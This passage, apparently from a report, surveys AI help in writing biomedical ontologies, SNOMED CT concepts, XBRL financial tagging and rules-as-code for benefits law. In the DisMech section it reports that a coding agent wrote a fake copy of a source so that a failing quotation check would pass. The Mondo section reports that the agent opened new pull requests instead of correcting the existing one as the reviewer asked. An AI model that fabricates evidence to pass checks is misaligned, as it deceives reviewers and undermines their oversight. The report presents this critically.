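Finally, domain experts reviewed the classes from the collaborative procedure that had not matched the reference ontology. They accepted all 31 of Gemini's, including "rigidity", "cognitive impairment" and "surgical intervention", and 85 of 97 across the four models in this part of the study. Rigidity is one of the main signs of Parkinson's disease, so the reference ontology was incomplete. Automatic scoring against a reference can therefore count correct classes as errors.

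The study is weaker evidence for collaboration than it appears from its numbers. During the collaborative procedure, both the people and the model compared the draft with the reference ontology, so they could see the answers while they worked. The experts re-examined only the collaborative drafts, so the final comparison with the single-prompt drafts is unfair. Bouchouras and colleagues also did not measure how often the experts agreed with one another, so the 88% acceptance rate could mean that the classes were good or that the experts were lenient. They acknowledge that the models were old and that they ran no significance tests.

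The models did much worse on relations between classes than on the classes themselves. On a measure that combines correctness and completeness, relations scored between 0% and 12% before expert review. In a separate test, the models had to translate a rule for detecting a missed dose into formal logic. The best attempt, by Anthropic's Claude, scored 20% for its logic. An alert depends on rules and relations like these, so sensible classes cannot make up for a faulty rule. The researchers did not connect any of the drafts to a working alert system, so the effect on patients is unknown.

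### Agents that edit Mondo and Uberon

Coding agents are language models that can open files, run commands and submit changes. Since at least 2025, one has used the GitHub account dragon-ai-agent to propose edits to the live files of Mondo and Uberon.

AI4Curation's *How to create an AI agent for GitHub actions* presents Mondo's set-up as a model for other projects. When someone mentions the agent in a GitHub discussion, the software checks that the mention qualifies. The agent then prepares a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it enters the ontology. Human editors also submit pull requests in the usual workflow that AI4Curation's *ODK-AI* describes, and a reviewer has to approve each one before anyone merges it.

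The Monarch Initiative's *Dragon-AI-Agent PR Analysis* (2025) covers the agent's 26 pull requests to Mondo up to 20 December 2025. Editors had merged 11, closed 14 and left one open. A second table lists 15 merged requests, only four of them without modifications, so the exact success rate is uncertain. The agent opened seven requests over two months for argyrophilic grain disease, a form of dementia, and editors closed them all. The reviewer repeatedly asked the agent to correct its existing request, but it opened new ones instead. It also mixed up two numbering systems for medical papers.

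Uberon (2025) had merged all 14 of the agent's requests by the same date, eight of them after changes. The difference from Mondo probably has little to do with the agent's ability, since the numbers are small and some of the Uberon jobs were as simple as fixing typos in labels. Some of Mondo's problems are also common in ordinary software. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues analysed 600 pull requests by coding agents and found that the reasons for rejection included duplicates and a lack of real engagement from reviewers.

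One of the merged Mondo requests closely resembles the first steps of the Tarn syndrome example. On 1 December 2025, editors accepted a change that made "viral respiratory tract infection" a parent of "common cold". The link looks medically sound. GitHub records show that the AI contributed to the change and that the project adopted it, but they don't show that any downstream decision changed as a result. The agent works on request, so a person may have chosen the parent and left only the editing to the agent.

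The failure types in the Monarch Initiative's summary are duplicates, badly formatted references, deletions where the agent should have added something, and ignored instructions. None is a medically wrong parent term or definition. The agent may rarely make medical errors, or reviewers may have missed them. The confidence result from DRAGON-AI suggests that reviewers notice formatting errors more reliably than medical ones. Specialists would have to re-examine the merged requests to find out which explanation is right.

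The account name is mostly how people can tell that an AI was involved. Anyone who opens a pull request can see whether dragon-ai-agent submitted it, which is more than most standards disclose. But that history stays on GitHub, and a hospital that downloads the finished ontology does not automatically receive it. The credits inside an entry can also be wrong. In one Uberon request for a new term, the agent named the wrong person as a contributor, and the mistake had to be fixed before the merge.

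Public evidence is more limited for the Gene Ontology. AI4Curation keeps copies of the Gene Ontology, Mondo, Uberon and the Cell Ontology for testing agents, with a warning not to merge the test versions. This is evidence of experiments on the Gene Ontology, but not of edits to the version that gene databases use.

### Errors that automated checks catch, and errors they miss

Suppose a model writes that a mitral cell is an olfactory bulb layer, when it should have written that the cell's body lies in that layer. If the ontology also states that nothing can be both a cell and a layer of tissue, a reasoner will report a contradiction. Without that statement, the reasoner will not detect the error and will infer that mitral cells are layers. Toro and colleagues note that many ontologies contain too few logical statements and suggest that models could generate more, though someone would have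 to check those too.

The real entry, which people wrote, has a subtler problem. It classifies the mitral cell as an interneuron. Many neuroscientists use that word only for cells whose fibres stay within one region of the brain, but according to the entry's own definition, the mitral cell's fibres extend out to the olfactory cortex. Others call any neuron an interneuron if it is neither sensory nor motor, and in that sense the link is correct. A researcher who searches for interneurons in the narrow sense will also get mitral cells. A reasoner finds no contradiction because it cannot interpret the written definition and no rule forbids the combination. The SNOMED CT link that placed a torn cerebral artery under aneurysms was plainly wrong, but a logic checker would accept it too.

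A reasoner can also spread an error. Uberon's logical definition of the tracheal mucosa, the lining of the windpipe, led to a false conclusion, and the agent proposed a correction. The correction triggered an automated warning about large-scale logical changes and went through five reviews.

Other automated checks compare an entry with outside sources. *Agentic Biomedical Curation*, a 2026 draft paper whose first author is Christopher Mungall of the DRAGON-AI team, describes such checks for DisMech, a database of how more than 1,600 disorders work. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex help write DisMech, which takes its terms from several ontologies but is not one itself. One check confirms that each code exists and is paired with its official label. It would reject an entry that paired "hypotonia" (low muscle tone) with HP:0001324, because that code means muscle weakness. Another check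 requires every quotation to appear word for word in the stored copy of its source.

An agent once supplied a quotation that was not in the source. The quotation check failed, and the agent's instructions were to resolve the failure, so it wrote a fake copy of the source that included the quotation, and the check passed. The developers have since banned hand-made copies and added a test for suspicious ones, but they concede that a well-made fake could still get through. The fabricated evidence would have misled a reviewer who relied on the check, though nothing suggests that the agent was trying to influence anyone's medical care.

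The draft argues that people cannot keep up with the volume that agents produce, and that human review turns into rubber-stamping. It proposes that people write the rules and software enforce them. The developers have planned an experiment to measure how many errors each check catches, but the draft contains no results yet, so the case for this approach rests on their experience so far. Some routine weekly updates to DisMech can already merge automatically once they pass the required checks. *Agentic Biomedical Curation* lists the errors that those checks cannot detect: a term that is too broad or too narrow, a genuine quotation that does not support the claim, and a real disease or gene that has the same name as the right one.

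## New SNOMED CT concepts written with GPT-4o for Korean hospitals

Kakao Healthcare, a South Korean company, runs a research platform that pools patient data from university hospitals. Each hospital has its own names for diagnoses and operations, so the company matches them to SNOMED CT codes and writes new concepts where none fits. By August 2024 its staff had written at least 34,401 new concepts, equal to about 9% of the number in the international edition. Their software includes OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is documented as translating Korean terms into English but has no clear part in defining the new concepts. This makes it a weaker case of AI authorship than DRAGON-AI.

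### How a SNOMED CT concept gets its place

A SNOMED CT concept has an identifier and names, and it can also have a logical definition made up of attributes. For example, an author can define lung hamartoma, a benign lump of disorganised lung tissue, as a disease with two attributes: its site is the lung, and its abnormal tissue is a hamartoma.

If the attributes are enough to identify the disease, a reasoner, which SNOMED CT users call a classifier, can work out the concept's parents. A concept without a sufficient definition is "primitive", and an author has to place it by hand. SNOMED International recommends that authors state only the nearest primitive ancestor of a new concept and let the classifier find closer parents. For lung hamartoma, that ancestor is "disease".

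The Tarn syndrome error can still occur with this method. The editor no longer has to remember the parent "disorder of aorta" but does have to enter the aorta as a site. If the editor enters only the joints, the drug alert still fails.

A set of rules called the Machine Readable Concept Model limits which attributes an author can give a concept. For instance, the rules allow a surgical method for an operation but not for a disease. An attribute can satisfy the rules and still be medically wrong.

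SNOMED International publishes the international edition every month, and countries and companies can add their own concepts in extensions to it. The editors of South Korea's national extension add concepts through an official authoring platform, according to SNOMED International. Kakao keeps a separate extension. Kakao Healthcare's *Mapping Clinical Terms to Standard Terminology for Multi-institutional Research Platform* gives 1000305 as the extension's namespace, the number that marks a concept as Kakao's. The namespace doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the concept.

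### From a hospital's term to a SNOMED CT code

*Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool handles a hospital's list of terms.

1. It removes stray symbols, and GPT-4o translates any Korean into English. Staff expand abbreviations by hand, because "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve.
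2. The software looks for an identical phrase among SNOMED CT's names and the terms that staff have already matched for other hospitals.
3. If it finds none, it turns the term into an embedding with a smaller OpenAI model and retrieves the SNOMED CT names closest in meaning. For diagnoses it searches only suitable categories, such as disorders and findings.
4. Once staff have confirmed a match, the software applies it to every other copy of the same term, including copies from other hospitals, unless the lists cover different subjects.

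If no concept fits, a mapper (a specialist who matches terms to codes) opens the authoring screen and picks an existing concept as a starting point. The software retrieves the nearest primitive ancestor, offers only the attributes the rules allow, and loads the existing concept's name as a template. It then runs the classifier and SNOMED International's validation software. According to Kakao Healthcare's *Improving Clinical Data Interoperability*, a review committee also checks the results with the mapping team.

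None of these authoring steps involves GPT-4o. Park and colleagues assign "concept generation tasks" to it in one sentence, but the only prompt they list as an appendix is for translation, and only about 1.5% of the terms needed translating. They also tried retrieval-augmented generation, the technique behind DRAGON-AI, in an early version, but the model failed to use SNOMED CT's hierarchy, and its answers were often identical to those of the plain embedding search. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might do much better.

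The embedding model probably has more influence than GPT-4o because it determines which candidates a mapper sees first. A mapper in a hurry might accept a similar but incorrect concept from the list, or write a new concept because the right one did not appear.

### How often the software agreed with the experts

Park and colleagues tested the software on 121,188 diagnosis codes and 51,978 surgical codes from four hospital networks with nine university hospitals. They compared its suggestions with manual matches. Five terminology experts and a physician had reviewed those matches at least twice, and two outside physicians had refined them further.

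The table shows how often the experts' answer was the software's first suggestion and how often it was among the first five. Each pair of figures gives the result for a search without the other networks' confirmed matches, then with them.

| Hospital network | Terms | First suggestion | First five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ewha Womans University | Diagnoses | 73.4% → 97.4% | 88.9% → 98.7% |
| | Surgery | 64.9% → 98.5% | 84.7% → 99.2% |
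| DongSan | Diagnoses | 72.7% → 97.2% | 88.2% → 98.5% |
| | Surgery | 66.6% → 97.9% | 85.2% → 98.7% |
| KyungHee University | Diagnoses | 67.9% → 81.4% | 85.5% → 92.8% |
| | Surgery | 59.7% → 65.1% | 81.1% → 84.7% |
| Korea University | Diagnoses | 69.3% → 73.2% | 87.0% → 89.7% |
| | Surgery | 61.6% → 66.1% | 79.0% → 82.6% |

The scores near 98% are little evidence of how well the AI works. Once the software could use the other networks' matches, it found 97.6% of Ewha's surgical terms by exact lookup, up from 18.5%. Park and colleagues suspect that some of the networks share a record system and therefore many of the same phrases. Korea University's results are a better indication of what would happen at a hospital with its own vocabulary. The first suggestion there was right for about three-quarters of diagnoses and two-thirds of operations.

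Even the lower scores may be slightly too high. The software searched Kakao's own edition of SNOMED CT, which includes concepts that Kakao's staff wrote for hospital terms. If they wrote some of those concepts for terms in the test, the concepts' names were based on the same phrases the software had to match.

The experts' answers may also be wrong. Park and colleagues did not measure how often the experts agreed with one another. In a 2026 discussion on SNOMED International's forum, *How should we measure quality in SNOMED CT?*, one participant cites agreement of around 75% between trained coders and attributes the disagreement to real ambiguity in the terminology. The Korean experts may have agreed more often than that, but a 97% match with one team's answers does not establish 97% accuracy.

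### Time saved, duplicates and rule violations

A team of six terminologists kept time logs over six months. With the software, the average time to match a term fell from 10 minutes to 2.4, and the time to write a new concept fell from 12 to 3. The share of terms that someone had to match by hand fell from 100% to 70%. The abstract's claim of up to 90% less manual work overall seems to come from one final step, where the time per dataset fell from 30 minutes to 3.

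This was a before-and-after comparison without a control group, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Kakao Healthcare's shorter account of the same software gives a much smaller reduction in mapping time. Several of the paper's authors work for Kakao, which has two patent applications pending on the technology.

The figures on the new concepts cover only two kinds of fault:

| | Before the software | With the software |
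|---|---|---|
| Concepts written | 15,637 | 34,401 |
| Duplicates | 122 (0.8%) | 46 (0.1%) |
| Violations of the attribute rules | 264 | 75 |

Both improvements are probably real, but they are not evidence about language models, because the menus that hide forbidden attributes and the classifier that detects duplicates are ordinary software. It is unclear whether the 34,401 concepts include the first 15,637. If they do, the fall in duplicates could partly come from cleaning up old ones.

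A "duplicate" here means two concepts with logically equivalent definitions. If one mapper defines a disease by its site and another defines the same disease by its cause, the classifier treats them as two different diseases. Neither count would include a concept with the wrong site either, because such a concept can still satisfy every rule.

### One new concept, from a local term to pooled data

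Park and colleagues illustrate the authoring screen with lung hamartoma, whose existing definition they copy as a starting point for a new concept. They don't follow a real new concept beyond this step, so the rest of this example is hypothetical.

Suppose a hospital's list contains "hamartoma, lower lobe of left lung" and SNOMED CT has only "hamartoma of lung". The mapper copies the general concept, changes the site to the lower lobe of the left lung and edits the name. Because SNOMED CT's anatomy places that lobe within the lung, the classifier files the new concept under "hamartoma of lung". Kakao stores the concept in its extension, links it to the hospital's term and reuses the link when another hospital uses the same term. A researcher who later searches the platform for "hamartoma of lung" and all the concepts beneath it finds these patients from both hospitals.

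If the hospital had written the term in Korean and GPT-4o had translated "hamartoma" as "haematoma", a collection of blood, a reviewer who read only the English would have seen a sensible phrase. The mapper might then have written "haematoma of lower lobe of left lung", which breaks no rule and duplicates no existing concept. The search for hamartomas would have missed these patients, and a study of lung bleeding would have included them. Nobody knows how likely such a mistake is because, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, they did not check the translations against a reference or analyse their errors.

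*Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool* also did not examine any research or care that relied on the new concepts. The journal lists no later articles that cite it, though that is weak evidence because the paper was published in March 2026. The platform certainly uses SNOMED CT codes. By the time of the paper, Kakao Healthcare had processed 189,455 terms from twelve university hospitals, and it reports that the matching improves how researchers select groups of patients. This shows that the concepts were adopted, but not that any of them changed a study's result.

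A concept that was correct when written can also go out of date. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) lists 19 concepts retired that month from a single branch on how diseases arise. Kakao's staff review such changes monthly but, according to the paper, update their own edition only once a year, by hand. Between updates, a Kakao concept can depend on an international one that has been retired.

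Kakao's concepts could also spread beyond its platform. SNOMED International's *Updated CRS Guidance April 2026* (2026) introduces rules for copying content from one extension to another, and an older version of the guidance covers promoting content from an approved extension to the international edition. There is no sign that any of Kakao's concepts has been copied or promoted in these ways.

### SNOMED International's position on AI

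SNOMED International states on its *Technologies* page, updated in September 2026, that AI in healthcare is safe only when verified clinical terminology constrains and governs its output. For example, if a model summarises a doctor's note as a diagnosis, software can require it to choose a real SNOMED CT concept.

The organisation has also built a benchmark with DrivenData, a company that runs data science competitions. It tests how well AI systems link phrases in clinical text to the right concepts. SNOMED International's *Measuring AI against SNOMED CT* reports that the benchmark grew out of a one-off challenge and now runs continuously.

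Other projects apply AI to the terminology itself. One is developing translation tools for languages with few digital resources. Another uses AI for quality assurance, detecting problems and creating tasks for the terminologists, with the aim of "ultimately supporting the concept modelling process itself". Concept modelling means writing definitions, so the organisation intends AI to assist with the content that is supposed to constrain AI.

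SNOMED International's mapping guide, *Considerations for AI-Assisted Maps*, is more cautious. It reports that AI has invented concepts and paired codes with the wrong descriptions. It advises projects to treat AI as an additional mapper, keep human review, and label which matches AI suggested and which a person approved. The organisation's quality assurance for its own mapping to ICD-10 is still manual. The guide's advice covers links between vocabularies, though, not new concepts.

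Other organisations besides Kakao are working on this. SNOMED International's *Program* (2026), for its October conference in Australia, lists an Australian talk on AI-augmented authoring and a Belgian poster on AI-assisted definitions for occupational diseases.

### Can a terminology check AI if AI helps write it?

A vocabulary that models helped write can still be used to catch some mistakes. For example, a lookup will reject a code that a model invented. Two hospitals that use the same code for the same condition can also still compare their data, even if a model drafted the definition.

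Medical mistakes are harder to catch. Suppose a model drafts the SNOMED CT entry for Tarn syndrome and leaves out the aorta. Later, another model trained on much the same texts reads a patient's notes and also overlooks the aorta. Its answer agrees with the entry, so a hospital might take it as independent confirmation even though both have the same gap. A human author could also have left out the aorta, but a person's omissions seem less likely to coincide with a model's. The Korean study does not address how much less likely.

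Participants in *How should we measure quality in SNOMED CT?* point out that existing quality measures mostly test structure. Authors consider medical correctness when they review content, but that review produces no figures that could demonstrate quality. So although SNOMED International would presumably answer that the terminology is verified, it is hard to say how good a check SNOMED CT is, even where people wrote all of it.

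Keeping AI out would not solve that problem, because human editors had overlooked the missing links that Hao and colleagues studied. An AI tool that finds such gaps makes the terminology a better check on other AI systems, as long as someone with independent medical knowledge judges its suggestions.

One proposal in the forum discussion would make part of that judgement testable. Authors would record facts that must stay true of a concept and searches that must always or never return it. For Tarn syndrome, a cardiologist could specify that a search for "disorder of aorta" must return the syndrome. The test would fail if an editor or a model left out the aorta, or if a later change removed it. The cardiologist would have to write the test without relying on the model's draft, or the test could have the same omission.

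Participants also suggest comparing how often hospitals use each code. If one hospital records a diagnosis frequently and a similar hospital never does, the concept may be unclear or misplaced. This evidence comes from patient records, so it is more independent of the people who wrote the terminology, although models increasingly help to code those records too.

Translation is another source of evidence, and AI could weaken it. Translators often discover that an English term is ambiguous when they can't express a distinction, such as "poisoning" versus "intoxication", in their own language. The forum participants want SNOMED International to treat these difficulties as a measure of quality, since an unclear concept can affect hundreds of others beneath it. A language model will usually translate an ambiguous term fluently without reporting a difficulty, unless asked to.

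## AI and the data standards of financial reporting

Companies label the numbers in their accounts with a shared vocabulary, much as the Korean hospitals code diagnoses, so that software can compare reports. Researchers have tested how well language models choose these labels, but no public record appears to show a model drafting part of an adopted financial standard. The evidence from finance therefore concerns what models can do and how widely their choices would spread, rather than any influence they have already had.

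### How XBRL works

XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) is a format in which companies report their accounts as tagged data. According to *FinTagging* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025), it dates from 1999 and 65 countries have adopted it. *The Role of the XBRL Standard in Optimizing the Financial Reporting* (2010) describes its two parts: an instance document, which contains the facts a company reports, and a taxonomy, which defines what those facts mean and how they relate.

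Each number in an annual report's tables has an underlying tag that names an element of a taxonomy, such as revenue or long-term debt. US companies use the US-GAAP taxonomy, which is named after the country's accounting rules and has 17,688 elements. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) releases a new version each year. *Herculean* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial work, explains that an element has a name, a data type and human-readable labels. The element also specifies whether the number applies to a date or a period, whether it is normally a debit or a credit, and which total it adds up to.

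If no element fits, a company can define its own. Altova's *Add Elements to a Taxonomy*, a software manual, shows an example company adding "OnboardAndOther" for revenue from items sold on board. Software that recognizes only the standard elements will skip such a number unless someone maps it. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier project that tried to match nearly 200,000 custom tags in US filings to standard ones.

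Several kinds of software rely on the tags. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires XBRL for financial statements, and the industry's Data Quality Committee checks the filings with automated rules. In *FinAuditing*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,545 of the committee's error messages about 372 companies. *Reclassified to Conform* (2026) describes investor software that uses the tags, dates and arithmetic in each filing to line up companies' accounts. Analysts can also write financial ratios as formulas made of tags, and *A Report on Financial Regulations Challenge at COLING 2025* (2024) tested language models on this skill. A lender could run such a formula over thousands of companies without opening their reports.

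### A loan under the wrong element

Suppose a company has $200 million of bonds, a $100 million long-term loan from an equipment supplier and $200 million of equity. It also has a bank agreement to borrow an amount "not to exceed $150 million", but has borrowed nothing under it. A lender's software adds up everything tagged as debt and divides the total by equity. The lender rejects any company whose ratio is above 1.25.

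| Millions of dollars | Correct tags | Supplier loan tagged as "other liability" | Unused credit tagged as money borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Supplier loan | 100 | not counted | 100 |
| Bank credit | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Total debt | 300 | 200 | 450 |
| Debt ÷ equity | 300 ÷ 200 = **1.5** | 200 ÷ 200 = **1.0** | 450 ÷ 200 = **2.25** |

The company passes a test it should fail if the supplier loan is under "other liability". An arithmetic check would not reveal the error, because the loan is still a liability and total liabilities have not changed. The ratio would also be 1.0 if the company had created its own element for supplier loans and the lender's formula did not include it.

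The error in the last column comes from misreading "not to exceed," which refers to the most a company may borrow, not what it owes. *Combee* (2026), a paper on AI agents that improve their own instructions, includes this distinction in a list of tagging rules. Confusing different values of the same debt could cause smaller distortions. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) notes that a debt amount can have separate tags for its face value, its fair value and its carrying amount (the value in the company's books). If the bonds' fair value had fallen to $180 million and the software used that figure, the ratio would be 1.4.

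A wrong tag affects one company's filing. But if the taxonomy defined long-term debt to exclude supplier loans, every company with such a loan would correctly tag it as something else, and all their debt ratios would fall. If a language model had written that definition, this would be second-order influence. Nearly all the experiments so far are about choosing tags, which is related to writing definitions but is a different skill.

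### Finding numbers and assigning concepts

To tag a report, someone has to find the numbers that need tags and then match each one to the right element. *FinTagging* tested these steps separately, using 142 US annual reports.

DeepSeek-V3 was best at finding numbers and identifying their type, such as a dollar amount or a percentage. It found 84% of them, but about 41% of its answers were wrong. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures and has a maximum of 1, was 0.69, compared with 0.54 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

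The models did much worse at assigning the concept. The software turned each element's definition into an embedding, shortlisted the 200 elements closest in meaning to the number's context, and asked the model to choose. DeepSeek-V3 chose correctly 19% of the time and GPT-4o 18%. When the researchers instead had models tag in a single step from the full taxonomy, all three models they tried scored zero.

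The shortlist was part of the problem, because it contained the right element only about a third of the time. When it did, DeepSeek-V3 picked the right one more than half the time. But when the researchers made sure the right element was always included, the model's overall accuracy rose only to 21%, so the added cases must have been far harder. Many were probably numbers from tables, for which the shortlist usually failed. The model also received only a short extract around each number, averaging about 60 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas an accountant would have the whole report.

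Results were much better on a narrower task. *XBRLTagRec* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used sentences in which the number was already marked. A small language model trained for the task wrote a description of the likely tag, a search found the ten closest official descriptions, and GPT-3.5 compared them over several rounds of voting. The top choice was right 86% of the time. But the F1 score was only 0.51 when every tag counted equally, so the system was much weaker on rare tags. The dataset has at most 2,794 tags and no tables.

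*Recognition Is Not Grounding* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test, shares several authors with *FinTagging*. It used 2025 annual reports in English, French and Greek from 90 companies. In one task, a model received marked numbers from different companies and had to name the concept they shared. In another, it received a concept and had to find every number that belonged to it.

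| Experiment | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| *FinTagging* | Find the numbers and their types | F1 of 0.69 (DeepSeek-V3) |
| *FinTagging* | Assign one of 17,688 concepts | 19% (DeepSeek-V3) |
| Hu and colleagues | Assign a concept to a marked number, from at most 2,794 | 86% (trained model with GPT-3.5) |
| Qian and colleagues | Name the shared concept, from 4 options | 99.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
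| Qian and colleagues | Find exactly the right set of numbers for a concept | 71.8% (Qwen3.5-122B) |

The scores of 19% and 99%, a year apart, are not directly comparable, because choosing from four options is far easier than choosing from 17,688, and Qian and colleagues used only concepts that several companies in each language had reported. Still, the eight strongest models in their study scored between 89% and 97.5% with twenty options that the researchers had picked to be confusing. Newer models are very likely better at this than GPT-4o was, and the researchers turned off the commercial models' step-by-step reasoning.

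When asked to find all the numbers matching a concept, each of those eight models missed at least one in 27% to 42% of the groups where it had correctly named the concept. Leaving out the supplier loan would have the same effect on the leverage ratio as tagging it wrongly.

Qian and colleagues also showed models four extracts without any concept names and asked which one was about something different. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 95% right. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had scored 98% with four named options but got only 36% on this task, where guessing would give 25%. The two tasks differ in other ways too, but this one is probably closer to writing a taxonomy, since an author defining a new element has no list of answers to choose from.

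### Whether a model could catch the error

*FinAuditing* gave 13 language models long sections of real filings and asked them to list the wrongly used tags. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, found at least one in only 12% of cases. In another task, GPT-4o was given two elements and asked which of three errors affected the link between them, and it was right 92% of the time. Models seem to be much better at explaining a problem than at finding it in tens of thousands of words.

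The 12% is weak evidence that models judge meaning poorly. The answer key came from the Data Quality Committee's messages, so the test included only errors that ordinary software had already caught. Some tags counted as wrong only because the filing had left them out of its declared arithmetic. A supplier loan reported under "other liability" might break no rule, in which case it could not have appeared in the test.

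*Reclassified to Conform* argues that comparison software should trust a tag less if a model assigned it. Filings would then have to record how each tag was chosen, which they normally do not. If many companies bought the same tagging tool, it could repeat one mistake across all their reports. A similar concern led to finance's rules for critical suppliers.

### Help for the people who write taxonomies

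The closest thing to AI drafting in this field is a set of informal trials at XBRL International, which maintains the format. In *Leveraging LLMs for Smarter Taxonomy Interactions*, Ramanan (2025) gave ChatGPT a spreadsheet of element labels and asked it to find redundant words. It flagged "for the reporting period", which is unnecessary because every element relates to a period. It also found that many sustainability labels added "upstream" and "downstream" to "value chain", which normally covers both.

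These are sensible edits, but a shorter label can change how people use an element. If an editor deleted "upstream" from a label meant to cover only suppliers, companies might include customers too. Ramanan suggests removing "upstream" and "downstream" only where a label covers both directions, and moving the detail into the longer description. The article is written for taxonomy authors and does not report that any published taxonomy adopted ChatGPT's suggestions.

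Taxonomy changes usually go through public consultation. XBRL International reports that FASB asked for comments on new elements for dividends paid in kind, and that Britain's Financial Reporting Council sought comments on its draft 2026 taxonomies. Accountants who read such a draft could catch a bad definition more easily than a missing element, such as one for supplier loans.

The Financial Industry Business Ontology (FIBO) covers a wider area, including loans, securities and derivatives. The EDM Council's *Financial Industry Business Ontology* describes it as a formal model that lets people and machines interpret financial data the same way. *OntoURL* (2025) includes FIBO in a benchmark of how well language models understand ontologies. According to that paper, the council develops FIBO and the Object Management Group, a standards body, standardises it.

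EDM Council's *Why Your AI Needs an Ontology* (2026) summarises an early experiment on 30 to 40 bank loan agreements. A language model alone extracted 60 to 70 items from each agreement with about 76% accuracy. A system that added a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts), a layer of shared definitions and FIBO scored above 95%. Because the system changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much FIBO contributed. The council also has an interest in promoting FIBO. The model used FIBO but did not extend it, and there appears to be no published test of a model adding concepts to FIBO the way DRAGON-AI does for biomedical ontologies.

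### Addresses in payment messages

ISO 20022, an international standard for payment messages, has separate address fields for the street, city and country, where older messages often had a block of free text. Citi's *The Importance of Data Structure* gives the example of a customer who lives on Cuba Ave in New York. In free text, sanctions software cannot tell whether "Cuba" is a street or a country, so a person has to check. With "Cuba Ave" in the street field, the payment goes through.

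In March, Payment Expert (2026) reported that the Swift network would stop supporting entirely free-text addresses in cross-border payments from November 2026, and that 44% of surveyed banks were not on track. Banks therefore had a strong reason to let AI convert their old records.

Vranopoulos's *SWIFT ISO 20022 Mandate for Structured Address Challenges* tested nine language models on converting addresses to a structured format. Twelve specialists in payments, IT and data science gave the models accuracy scores between 23% and 70%. One model passed every automated check of the message's structure, but the specialists gave it only 57%. The test used only 15 addresses, and some of the models were old, such as Llama 2.

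The prompts also told the models to fill in missing elements. If an old record has no country, the model's guess could decide whether sanctions software stops the payment. This affects the data in a standard's fields, but none of the models helped design the fields themselves. Vranopoulos concludes that people still need to review the results.

### The Financial Data Transparency Act

In the United States, the Financial Data Transparency Act of 2022 requires nine financial regulators to agree on common data standards: the SEC, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the National Credit Union Administration, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

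The agencies proposed a joint rule in 2024 and received more than 150 distinct comments, according to Mayer Brown's *US Regulators Finalize Data Standards to Implement the Financial Data Transparency Act* (2026). They published the final version in June 2026. It uses the Legal Entity Identifier, an ISO standard, to identify companies and other legal entities. XBRL US (2026) quotes a description of the properties data formats should have, including schemas with machine-readable taxonomies or ontologies that "clearly define the semantic meaning of the data".

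The proposal also included FIGI, a common code for financial instruments. Natale and Malakian (2026) report in *US regulators remove FIGI proposal from joint FDTA rules* that the final rule left it out. KPMG notes another change, to an option in ISO 8601, the date standard.

The joint rule took effect on 1 October 2026, but the SEC's *Financial Data Transparency Act Joint Data Standards* (2026) states that it changes no reporting requirement by itself. Each agency must first consider the standards for its own data collections and adopt them through a separate rule or other action. In June, FedScoop's *After financial agencies’ ‘Herculean effort’ on joint data standards, the wait begins* described implementation as still some way off. Those later agency decisions will determine which definitions banks and other firms have to follow. A model that helped draft them could therefore affect far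 more companies' reporting than one that tags a single company's accounts.

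## Turning benefits law into computer code with language models

Agencies that pay benefits need someone to turn the statute into software that applies it. "Rules as code" means publishing a law's conditions in a form that computers can run. The program may decide a claim or only advise an official or applicant. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a March 2025 report by Georgetown University's Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute, quotes the OECD's definition, which calls the code "an official version of rules".

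*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces the practice of turning law into code to a 2018 New Zealand programme and lists projects in Denmark, France and Australia, though most of this work is still at the pilot stage. These projects start from laws that people have already written, but some governments also use chatbots to draft laws.

Before a program can apply a benefits law, someone has to decide what each word means. OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) maintains that encoding a law does not affect its interpretation, because the legal text remains binding. A judge would presumably agree, but applicants deal with the program's interpretation long before any judge considers their case.

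### Two fields in a four-line law

Suppose a statute creates a heating grant:

1. A household may claim $100 for each month in which it qualifies.
2. A household qualifies if its monthly income is below $2,000.
3. Income does not include child support.
4. The benefits office must recover any grant it paid to a household that did not qualify.

A programmer, or a language model, will probably create one field called "household" and another called "monthly income", then compare the income with 2,000. The comparison is easy, but the fields are hard to define because the statute doesn't specify who belongs to the household or how to calculate monthly income. A household could be everyone at an address or only the people who share living costs. Monthly income could be what the household earned that month or its yearly earnings divided by 12.

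Mia earns $5,000 a month from January to June, then loses her job and earns nothing for the rest of the year. She rents a room from Omar, who earns $2,300 a month, and they keep their money separate. She claims the grant for July to December.

| "Household" | "Monthly income" | Income for July | Mia's grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who share costs | Earnings that month | $0 | $600 over six months |
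| People who share costs | Yearly earnings ÷ 12 | $2,500 | Nothing |
| Everyone at the address | Earnings that month | $2,300 | Nothing |
| Everyone at the address | Yearly earnings ÷ 12 | $4,800 | Nothing |

All four programs run without an error message. If the office had already paid Mia and later recalculated with the yearly average, line 4 would make the office demand the $600 back. If its database stores only yearly totals, the office can't switch to monthly earnings without collecting the data again.

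Real statutes often define such terms, but not always in the same way. An earlier Beeck Center report, *Benefit Eligibility Rules as Code*, recommended that the US government further harmonise the definitions its main income-tested programmes use.

### The Georgetown experiments

Between June 2024 and February 2025, the Georgetown team ran four experiments on the rules of SNAP, which helps people with low incomes buy food, and Medicaid, which covers their medical care. They used GPT-4o and the web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. These are now several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but the kinds of mistakes they made are still useful to know.

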